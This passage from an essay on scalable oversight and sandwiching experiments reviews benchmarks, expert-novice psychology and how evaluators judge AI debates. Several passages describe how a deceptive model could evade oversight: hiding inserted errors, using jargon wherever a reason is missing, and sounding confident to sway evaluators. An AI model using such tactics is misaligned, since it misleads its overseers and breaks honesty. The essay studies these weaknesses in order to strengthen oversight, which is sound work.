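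An AI system has also outperformed physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and the physicians worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

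Microsoft tested only generalist physicians working alone, although hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the study, objecting that 21 generalists were too few and that the researchers had denied them textbooks and colleagues. Allowing reference materials in the new study raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the objection had some merit. The right team of specialists might do better still, but nobody has shown that such a team scores above 83%, which researchers would need to do before using it as the upper layer of an experiment.

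The formula for the gap recovered fails here because the system outscores the physicians. MAI-DxO alone scores 83%, and the physicians score 36%. If evaluators using a protocol with MAI-DxO reached 88%, the formula would give (88 − 83) / (36 − 83) = −0.11, a negative score for an improvement. Researchers instead have to measure against the reference answers, which can no longer be based on what a physician would have said.

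### Confirmed outcomes

The journal publishes a final diagnosis with each case, so Microsoft could score cases that most physicians got wrong. The people who made those diagnoses could consult specialists and watch the illness develop. Because they knew how the case had turned out, they did not need to be smarter than MAI-DxO.

Outcomes can therefore confirm answers that no expert could have given at the time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) gives an example from a study of hospital patients. One had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model read the records and suggested that a history of lupus might explain the symptoms. The model was right, as eventually became clear even to doctors who had not thought of lupus.

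An outcome can confirm a prediction without showing whether the reasoning behind it was good. A poker player can bet well and lose. If an evaluator rejects an argument for surgery and the patient recovers without it, the evaluator may have spotted a flaw or may have been lucky, and it takes many cases to tell the difference. Outcomes also exist only for what people did. If a laboratory follows a model's advice and gets a mediocre result, nobody learns what a plan it rejected would have produced. Even a correct diagnosis may not have helped anyone. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation it describes did not establish patient outcomes.

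### Information that only the experimenter has

Instead of waiting for an outcome, researchers can use a fact they know and others don't, such as the animal in Irving and Askell's photograph or the contents of Zhou and colleagues' target documents. Such facts remain usable as models improve, because even a model that knows more than every zoologist can't see a photograph it hasn't been shown.

Such a reference fully establishes the correct answer, but it provides little evidence about skill. An evaluator who can't see the photograph lacks information and would recognise a dog if shown it, whereas someone who can't follow a proof in quantum field theory would still be lost after seeing the whole proof. An experiment with hidden facts tests whether evaluators can catch a model lying about something they could understand, but overseeing a more capable system will often mean judging things they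 can't understand.

### Planted errors and *FindTheFlaws*

When researchers use a planted error, they also know something the evaluator doesn't, but the evaluator sees the whole solution and needs skill to find the error. The researchers know that the solution contains a mistake, and usually where, because they or a model put it there.

*FindTheFlaws* is the largest attempt so far to build references like this for oversight experiments. Four of its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming. The fifth, CELS, is a mixed collection that includes law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Some of the flaws are planted, and others are mistakes that models made without being asked to. Recchia and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could tell correct solutions from flawed ones and identify the flaws. The last two columns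 give the share of flaws that the best model and the experts identified correctly.

| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Who confirmed them | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions | Two clinicians | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Deceptive solutions, revised by specialists | Specialists, mostly with doctorates | 69% | Not tested |
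| Modified TheoremQA | Errors that GPT-4 inserted into worked solutions | The researchers | 87% | Not tested |
| Python650 | GPT-4's arguments that programs did or did not work | Two programmers | 77% | 60% |
| CELS, law | Arguments that models wrote for opposing answers | Three lawyers | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, Lojban | As above | Two experienced speakers | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | As above | Two doctors | 82% | 85% |

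Models matched or beat the experts in most of these fields. But a low expert score may not mean that the experts were bad at the task. Researchers counted an expert as right when a model judged the expert's description of the flaw equivalent to one that another expert had written. Two competent programmers who object to different things in the same argument would score badly. The 34% in medicine comes from individual clinicians, and Recchia and colleagues accept that a panel might have done better.

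The annotations show how often experts disagree. In the surgical arguments, both doctors objected to 598 sentences and only one objected to another 479, so they agreed on just 56% of the sentences that either objected to. The researchers marked the disputed sentences as ambiguous and left them out of the scoring. This makes the reference more reliable but also removes the sentences on which an evaluator would most need help.

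The problem was worse in medicine. To get hard questions, Recchia and colleagues chose 319 from a medical exam so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them, according to the official key. Two clinicians then answered each question and assessed GPT-4's reasoning without seeing the key. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician agreed with the key on only 51% to 59% of the questions, and on 97 questions neither gave the official answer. Part of the reason may be that most of the clinicians were trained in Britain and the exam is American. But the selection method also favours bad questions, because choosing those on which a good model disagrees with the key will pick out mistakes in the key.

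The clinicians' opinions may not have been independent of the model either. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that GPT-4 did badly on this set. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with GPT-4 less often after the warning (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The others, who each answered a share of the questions, hardly changed. The warning is a likelier explanation for the first clinician's improvement than easier questions, which should have improved the others' answers too. Experts who supply reference answers should therefore commit to their own answers before they see the model's.

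Programs gave more reliable reference answers, because test cases had confirmed the planted bugs. Two programmers still disagreed with each other or with the researchers on 32 of the problems, which a computer science lecturer settled. The tests could not check the arguments about the programs. In 323 of 648 cases, the programmers found a flaw in an argument that had reached the correct verdict. The best model identified only 40% of such flaws, and the experts 26%. If the reference answer covers only the verdict, an evaluator could accept all of those flawed arguments and still get full marks.

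Planting an error in a solution guarantees that the solution is wrong in at least one place, but the rest may also contain errors. The planted error also may not resemble the errors of a model that is trying to deceive. A model that inserts a bug on request has less reason to hide it well than a model whose reward depends on nobody noticing. Evaluators who catch 90% of planted errors may therefore catch a much smaller share of a deceptive model's errors.

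### Machine-checked proofs and the experts who review them

In mathematics, a program can do much of the checking. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, regardless of its length or author. A chess engine can supply the best move in positions that no human player understands, but it is only a very strong player and can be wrong, whereas a proof checker's result on the logic is final.

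A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Lojban questions are a small example. A parser had confirmed that one sentence in each pair was grammatical, yet one of the two reviewers argued that 18 of the questions had no correct answer, because both sentences broke a rule about sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. The parser had applied its rules correctly, but the reviewers disagreed about whether those were the right rules.

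Mathematicians had to do this kind of reviewing on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a proof checker could verify. For the rest, readers had to rely on human review of results that no human had been able to obtain.

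OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on related constructions. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repairs to proofs and corrections to statements.

A mathematician can confirm a wrong sign without being able to solve the problem, so expert review can remain useful after a model surpasses the experts. But 3 out of 722 is only a minimum for the number of faulty manuscripts. Estimating the actual number would require careful reviews of a random sample, and the reviewers would still miss any error too subtle for them. The 722 manuscripts also aren't 722 independent tests of the model, since a single mistake invalidated three of them.

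On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A computer had already checked the proof when a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

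Once the logic of such a proof has been verified, expert reviewers can concentrate on whether its definitions describe the theory. This takes deep knowledge of physics and mathematics, but far less than finding the proof would, and the definitions are much shorter than the argument built on them. History matters too, since a proof checker would not have detected the missing credit. In a sandwiching experiment, though, the committee would be the evaluators, not the experts, because its members judged work beyond their own and no better-informed group can say whether they judged it correctly.

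## How experts' knowledge differs from novices'

Experts know more facts than novices, and they also organise what they know differently. Psychologists who compare the two groups have found that experts see patterns where novices see separate details, and that experts classify problems by how to solve them. Giving evaluators a search engine did not remove most of the difference on GPQA, where non-experts with web access still scored far below the experts. An evaluator may lack the facts, the ability to see the patterns or the ability to classify the problems, and help with one of these may not make up for the others.

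### Patterns on a chessboard

Much of this research began with chess. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to reproduce it. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players remembered less than the beginner had with real positions. The master's better memory was specific to chess positions that made sense.

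Chase and Simon proposed that players remember "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as single units. They timed the players and treated a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the start of a new chunk. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three common types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of the same colour. Researchers later estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

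This matters for an experiment in which a beginner judges a debate about a chess position. The beginner can see every piece, so no information is missing. But if one debater says White's king is badly defended, a master can recognise the pattern at a glance, while the beginner has to work through the pieces one at a time and may lose track.

Later work corrected the claim that masters lose their whole advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 sets of results and found that the strongest players did better than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small: for every 400 points on the chess rating scale, players remember about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for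 domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same pattern in fields such as music and programming. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for weak results that probably went unpublished. This small advantage supports the idea of chunks, because a few familiar patterns will appear on a random board by chance and a master knows more of them.

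The 1973 experiment was also tiny. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, point out that its only master was out of practice and that the players could pick up only as many pieces at once as fit in one hand. The masters in their own experiment used much larger chunks. Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently used chunks grow into "templates", large patterns with empty slots for the details that vary from game to game. A template is linked in memory to typical plans and moves, so a master who recognises a position already has some idea of what to do.

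### How people sort physics problems

Experts and novices also differ in which problems they consider alike. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced PhD students, who served as the experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants had to group problems that they would solve in similar ways, without pencil or paper, so they could not solve the problems first.

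All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, one of which was a merry-go-round, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. The PhD students most often paired problems that did not look alike. Six of the eight put two problems together because conservation of energy solves both, and six made another pair that Newton's second law solves. The two groups created about the same number of categories. The PhD students took 45 seconds per problem while the undergraduates took 30, perhaps because finding the underlying principle takes more thought than noticing a slope.

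For a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the physical laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in their final question but required different laws. A novice sorted the problems almost entirely by their objects. This novice could name a principle without recognizing where it applied. One category was called "conservation of energy", but both problems in it merely mentioned energy and required conservation of momentum.

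Chi and colleagues also asked two experts and two novices to talk for three minutes about various types of problem. When asked about slopes, one novice described in detail the angle, the block, its mass and height, and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, then described much the same features as the novice. The novice knew a lot about slopes but had few methods for using that knowledge.

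In another test, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had circled too, but the two groups used these words differently. One physicist could infer from "neglecting friction" that no outside force was acting and that momentum was therefore conserved, whereas novices named friction itself as the important feature. A debater who quotes the crucial sentence to an evaluator may therefore achieve little, because the evaluator may already have noticed the sentence without seeing what it implies.

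The two groups differ less sharply than the original results suggest. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 students. One class of 109 sorted a set that included the only seven original problems still available. The table gives the share of participants who used each category.

| Category | Undergraduates, 1981 (8) | PhD students, 1981 (8) | Algebra-based course, original problems (109) | Calculus-based course, new problems (180) |
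|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | – | 19% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 37.5% | – | 16% | 2% |
| Newton's laws | – | 75% | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 75% | 31% | 73% |

Mason and Singh found it hard to understand why none of the undergraduates in 1981 had used the expert categories. But Chi and colleagues listed only categories that more than one person in a group had used, so one of the eight students could have used a category marked with a dash. If 31% of students use energy principles, a random group of eight will include at most one such student about 24% of the time. The original result for these problems could therefore be partly due to chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the difference between that result and the 73% in the calculus-based course, although those students sorted different problems.

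Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report that most attempts to repeat the experiment fail and that the failures rarely get published. In one earlier study, Veldhuis found a clear difference between professors and students only with problems built so that each had one obvious surface feature and one principle. When Wolf and colleagues asked 18 professors and 23 students to sort 50 problems, most of the variation came from a difference in sorting style that was unrelated to expertise. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface similarity misled experts too, even though they relied mostly on principles.

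The evidence suggests that novices tend to judge by appearances more than experts do, but the two groups overlap a lot. Researchers can't assume that everyone who has taken only one course in a subject will judge by appearances, so they need to test the people they recruit.

Language models may now sort problems more like the experts. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, asked GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 questions from old final exams, using the same instruction as Chi and colleagues. The model grouped them under headings such as forces, momentum and circuits. These resemble textbook chapter titles, so the result is only modest evidence of expert-like organisation. When Kortemeyer asked the model to act like an undergraduate while solving a problem, it changed its tone but hardly changed its method. A model playing a novice evaluator may therefore keep the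 concepts that a real novice lacks.

### When students remember more than doctors

Stronger chess players remember more, but in medicine, people partway through training sometimes remember more than either beginners or experts, which psychologists call the intermediate effect.

In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) tested 120 people: 24 first-year students of other health sciences, who stood in for laypeople; 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year; and 24 specialists in internal medicine. All the participants read a 270-word description of a young man with endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart. They then wrote down everything they could remember, gave a diagnosis and explained what was happening in the patient's body.

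Diagnostic accuracy rose steadily with training, but memory of the text did not. Among people who had three and a half minutes to read, the medical students remembered the most, and the specialists remembered even less than the laypeople. The specialists' accounts contained about five times as many summaries as the sixth-year students' accounts. A specialist might write "septic condition", which covers 26 of the 71 pieces of information in the text.

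The explanations showed the same difference. A fourth-year student used 42 separate statements to try to account for almost every symptom. The student attributed the bacteria to a cat bite, but the answer credited in the scoring key was contaminated needles. A specialist with 11 years' experience needed only ten statements. Schmidt and Boshuizen believe that experience packs detailed biological knowledge into a smaller number of broad clinical concepts, a process they call encapsulation. Students still have to build an understanding of the case from the details, which takes time and leaves the details in memory.

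That account predicts that having less time should hurt students' recall more than specialists', and it did. When participants had only 30 seconds to read, the students remembered much less, the specialists' recall hardly changed, and the intermediate effect disappeared. The effect returned in a second experiment, where everyone again had 30 seconds but first talked about what they knew of endocarditis.

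The intermediate effect does not appear reliably, however. Five years later, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998), in *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, ran nearly the same experiment with four cases and found that recall rose with expertise at every level, because the specialists wrote much fuller accounts than those in the earlier experiment. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found an intermediate effect in dentistry, where fifth-year students remembered more than both earlier students and experts. Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, found that instructions to analyse a case more deeply changed how much experts remembered, but not how much anyone else did. Experts can apparently work with either the details or the summary, depending on what they think the task requires.

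Diagnosis improved with training in both the 1993 experiment and the attempt to repeat it, regardless of how memory changed. Medical abilities therefore don't all increase together with training. If a fourth-year student and a specialist both evaluate a model's diagnosis, the student may well write the longer and more detailed critique. Researchers who took detail as a sign of ability would then wrongly rank the student above the specialist.

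### Talking like an expert

People can also learn to talk about a field without learning to do its work, an ability the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise. The idea came from Collins's many years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, Collins became so fluent in their language and culture that he could essentially pass as one of them. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) argues that people acquire expertise by spending time in a community of experts. On this view, someone who has only read the textbooks will still sound like an outsider.

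Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, which works like a Turing test with a person in place of the computer. A judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone who can only talk about the subject, and tries to work out which is which. In one version, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges talked about colour with people and could not tell who was colour-blind. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, so they know what to say about it.

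Collins also played the game as a gravitational-wave physicist, which *Nature* reported in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". If physicists can mistake a sociologist for a colleague, an evaluator who knows much less than they do cannot take fluent technical language as a sign that a model is competent.

The imitation game tests only what people can do in conversation. A colour-blind person can explain that ripe tomatoes are red and still be unable to pick the unripe one out of a bowl. Similarly, a journalist who has covered surgery for 20 years could probably follow a debate between two surgeons, ask sensible questions and notice an argument that no surgeon would make. This could be a real advantage in debate, where evaluators work mainly with words, but it would be much less useful if the dispute depended on what a scan showed. The imitation game doesn't test whether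 people like this make better evaluators than complete outsiders, so researchers would have to test that directly.

### How far expertise carries over to other fields

Researchers often recruit evaluators who are experts in a field other than the one being tested, as Rein and colleagues did for GPQA. How much of their knowledge transfers depends on how closely the two fields are related.

The patterns that chess players learn are very specific. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* reports that players remembered less when they saw a mirror image of a position, even though all the relationships between the pieces were the same. The patterns are also of no use outside chess. Gobet and Simon's 1996 review describes a study from the 1920s in which top masters did better than other people on memory tests with chess material, but not on unrelated tests.

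Chess players may still have an advantage in general ability. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of many studies and found that chess players did better than non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. This doesn't show that playing chess made them better at anything else, because intelligent people may be more likely to take up the game and keep playing.

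Expertise carries over much further between neighbouring specialties. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found that physicians process cases outside their own specialty in essentially the same way as cases within it. Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, found that doctors from other specialties were slower and less accurate than specialists but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, mostly concentrated on the same parts of a case.

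A physicist who judges an argument about contract law is therefore an intelligent layperson, while a heart specialist who judges a case of kidney disease is a slightly worse expert. An experiment that calls both "non-experts" may be testing two different situations. The evidence is indirect because these studies measured how well people remember and diagnose cases, whereas an evaluator has to judge someone else's reasoning.

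### Four things an evaluator may lack

These studies suggest four separate gaps in an evaluator's knowledge. The evaluator may lack facts, such as what a term means. Someone with the facts may still lack the concepts for representing the problem, like the novice who knew the phrase "conservation of energy" but applied it to the wrong problems. Someone with both may lack practised procedures, as a colour-blind person does with tomatoes or a medical journalist does with scans. Finally, an evaluator may have no sense of what is normal in the field. Chase and Simon's master had this sense, and complained that some positions in the experiment looked "unreasonable". Doctors develop a similar sense, which Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt studied in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise* by asking people at four levels of training to describe a typical patient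 with a given disease.

All four gaps can appear in a single case. Suppose a model writes a treatment plan for a 74-year-old woman who has been vomiting for two days and has a swollen abdomen. She had a hysterectomy 20 years ago, and the model concludes that scar tissue from it is blocking her bowel. It recommends fluids, a tube to drain her stomach and three days of waiting. The notes also record a pulse of 115 after a night of fluids and a small, tender lump in her groin, which the model attributes to a swollen gland.

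The lump is really a femoral hernia. A loop of bowel has pushed through a gap at the top of the thigh and become trapped. It may lose its blood supply and die, so the woman needs an operation that day. A layperson would find the plan hard to fault, because its general statements are true and looking them up would confirm them. Scar tissue is the most common cause of this kind of blockage, such blockages often clear without surgery, and glands in the groin do swell.

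| What may be missing | Surgeon | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Knows that bowel can become trapped in the groin, especially in older women | Has never heard of a femoral hernia and so doesn't think of looking it up |
| Concepts | Sees a blockage that may have cut off the bowel's blood supply, which connects the lump with the vomiting | Sees vomiting after an old operation, with the lump as a separate, minor complaint |
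| Procedures | Follows the bowel on the scan to the point where it is blocked | Can open the same scan but can't find that point |
| Sense of what is normal | Expects fluids to have slowed the pulse by now, and is worried that they have not | Can look up the normal range, but does not know how quickly the pulse should have improved |

A debate could fill some of these gaps. An honest debater could say that a tender lump in the groin of someone with a blocked bowel may be a trapped hernia. The layperson could confirm this in any surgical textbook and would then have a reason to connect the lump with the vomiting. But if the opponent replies that the scan shows the blockage higher up, next to the old scar, the layperson has to read the scan to settle the disagreement, and definitions and quotations can't teach someone to do that in an afternoon. Similarly, if the debaters disagree about whether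 a pulse of 115 is worrying in this patient, the layperson has not seen enough patients to know which of them is right.

Other evaluators would have trouble with different steps. A fourth-year medical student might remember both the lump and the pulse, know what a femoral hernia is, and still accept the plan because scar tissue seemed to explain everything. The medical journalist might have heard surgeons say that they always examine the groin when a bowel is blocked, and ask about it at once, but would be no better than the layperson at reading the scan.

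Experiments that hide a text from the evaluator create only the first of the four gaps. A debate that works well in such an experiment may still fail for the layperson with the treatment plan, who has already read the whole plan.

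## How novices and experts go wrong when judging answers

An evaluator only has to judge an answer, not produce one. Judging is often easier, as when a mathematician confirms a sign error in a proof that no mathematician could have written. But it also allows mistakes that solving does not. People usually get stuck when they try to solve a problem they don't understand, but they can read a finished answer to the end and think they have understood it.

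Being good at a task helps people judge other people's answers to it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. Several weeks later, they invited back the students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. Each student read five other people's tests and estimated how many questions each person had answered correctly. The weaker students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the stronger students' by about 1.8. The weaker students could still partly tell good tests from bad ones. Only 36 students judged the tests, so the exact difference between the groups is uncertain.

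### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't check it. But a layperson might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable, though not conclusive, sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

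Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert believes 80% of true claims of a certain kind and 40% of false ones. If a layperson thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, learning that the expert believes it should change the odds by

P(expert believes it | true) / P(expert believes it | false) = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2

The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same belief independently would double the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second person simply believes whatever the first one does, the relevant ratio is

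P(follower agrees | expert believes it, true) / P(follower agrees | expert believes it, false) = 1 / 1 = 1

The probability stays at 67% no matter how many followers agree. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees only some of the time, as long as they are equally likely to agree whether the expert is right or wrong.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle that a follower's agreement adds no evidence is not always true, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could add evidence if, for example, the follower were good at choosing whom to follow. But copies of a language model don't choose whom to resemble, so that exception would not apply to them.

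Information about experts' interests is often easier for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction that they could not have made. For example, someone who can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will cross their town can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

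In debate, the two "experts" are often copies of one model, which removes most of this evidence.

| Source of evidence | Two human experts | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One may answer objections better | One may answer objections better |
| Agreement from others | Counts if they are partly independent | More copies add little |
| Appraisals and credentials | May favour one expert | The same for both |
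| Interests and biases | May favour one expert | The same if both are rewarded for winning |
| Track record | May favour one expert | The same for both |

When two copies of the same AI system debate, only their arguments can favour one side. If one human expert argues better than another, a layperson can infer that the better arguer probably knows more. Two copies know the same things, so a consistent advantage has to come from the positions they defend. Debate is designed to reveal this advantage, but it points to the truth only if true positions are easier to defend in front of that particular evaluator.

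Asking ten more copies of the model can remove random slips, but a mistake that the model learned in training will probably appear in all ten. A different model might add evidence, although its training data may contain the same mistake. The model's track record still helps the evaluator decide how far to trust it in general. The protocol can also have a track record. If researchers have checked 100 earlier debates and the winner was right in 80, the evaluator has a reason to trust the winner of the next similar debate.

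*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue and assessing the people. Goldman and later philosophers chose to assess the people because experts have such an advantage on the issue itself. When the debaters are two copies of one model, assessing them can't settle the disagreement. The evaluator has to assess the issue instead, which these philosophers considered very unpromising, and the only new help is the debaters' arguments.

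### Thinking one has understood

An evaluator who relies on arguments needs to know whether they understand them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how something works until they try to explain it. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants reported less understanding after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts (such as national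 capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

It is less clear why the ratings fall. In three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023), people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual explanation, that people discover specific gaps in their knowledge, doesn't account for this, because thinking about zippers can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow. So making evaluators explain an answer before they judge it could lower their confidence in everything, including the answers that are right.

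*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they see its source as an authority.

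### Jargon, fluency and confidence

Laypeople find a shallow explanation more convincing when it contains technical terms. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, using nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular. One was that some sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can produce visible light. Another version referred to charged leptons and electromagnetic waves but was just as circular.

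Adding jargon to circular explanations made people rate them 0.68 points more satisfying. Replacing plain words in these explanations with jargon raised their ratings by 0.40 points, even though people found these versions harder to understand. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not improve their ratings, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered them by 0.39 points.

Cruz and Lombrozo believe that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" support this view, because they also made circular explanations more satisfying even though nobody could have learned anything from them. A dishonest debater could exploit this by using a technical term wherever a reason is missing. This would help an honest debater less, because they have a complete explanation to give.

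Asking people a follow-up question that they could answer only if the explanation had been complete reduced the effect. So did having them write their own explanation, after which they rated the circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower and the plain ones 0.13 points higher. This is more encouraging than Meyers's result, because people didn't just become more critical of everything. But the ratings measured how satisfying an explanation was, and someone can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

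A confident manner can mislead people in the same way. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses. RLHF could likewise train language models to sound certain, which they can do even in a written transcript.

### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning famously claimed that weak evaluators don't know they are weak. On a grammar test, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 61st. Kruger and Dunning found similar results with logic problems and with judging how funny jokes were. They argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to produce one, so those who lack it make mistakes and can't see them.

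Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that the pattern could be mostly statistical. People's estimates of their own performance are only loosely related to how well they did, so those with the lowest scores will, on average, give estimates closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. People also tend to rate themselves as above average. Together, these two effects would produce nearly the same pattern even if nobody had any insight into their own performance and everyone guessed the 65th percentile.

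| Grammar test | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile | 10th | 89th |
| Students' own estimate | 61st | 70th |
| Error in their estimate | +51 | −19 |
| Error if everyone guessed the 65th | +55 | −24 |

Krueger and Mueller also pointed out that test scores are partly luck. Some people in the bottom quarter just had a bad day, and their estimates may reflect their real ability better than the test does. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, tried to correct for this. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results on an exam and used a second exam five weeks later to measure how consistent the scores were. They then calculated what the relationship between estimates and scores would be if the exam were perfectly reliable:

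corrected slope = observed slope / reliability

The students' ranks on the two exams had a correlation of 0.52. Dividing the slope between guessed and actual ranks by this figure reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate from 49 percentile points to about 44, so luck in the scores explains only a small part of the overestimate. But the correction doesn't answer the rest of the objection. If everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the slope would be zero, and the correction would leave it at zero. The bottom quarter would then appear to have a special lack of insight, even though no student had any insight into their own rank.

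Burson, Larrick and Klayman raised a different objection in 2006. When a task feels hard, everybody thinks they have done worse than other people, so the weakest performers look accurate and the strongest look too modest. Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that their exam was hard, with the bottom quarter averaging only 22.2 points out of 40, and that these students still overestimated themselves. Even when they estimated their score, which required no comparison with others, they guessed 30.4 on average. The top quarter guessed 32.9 and got 34.8. Here too, though, the errors would be similar if everyone had guessed 32, the average estimate.

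The same paper describes a university debating tournament where speakers learned their results only after six rounds. Speakers in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates, but had won 22%. Despite plenty of debating experience, they often misjudged which side had persuaded the judge.

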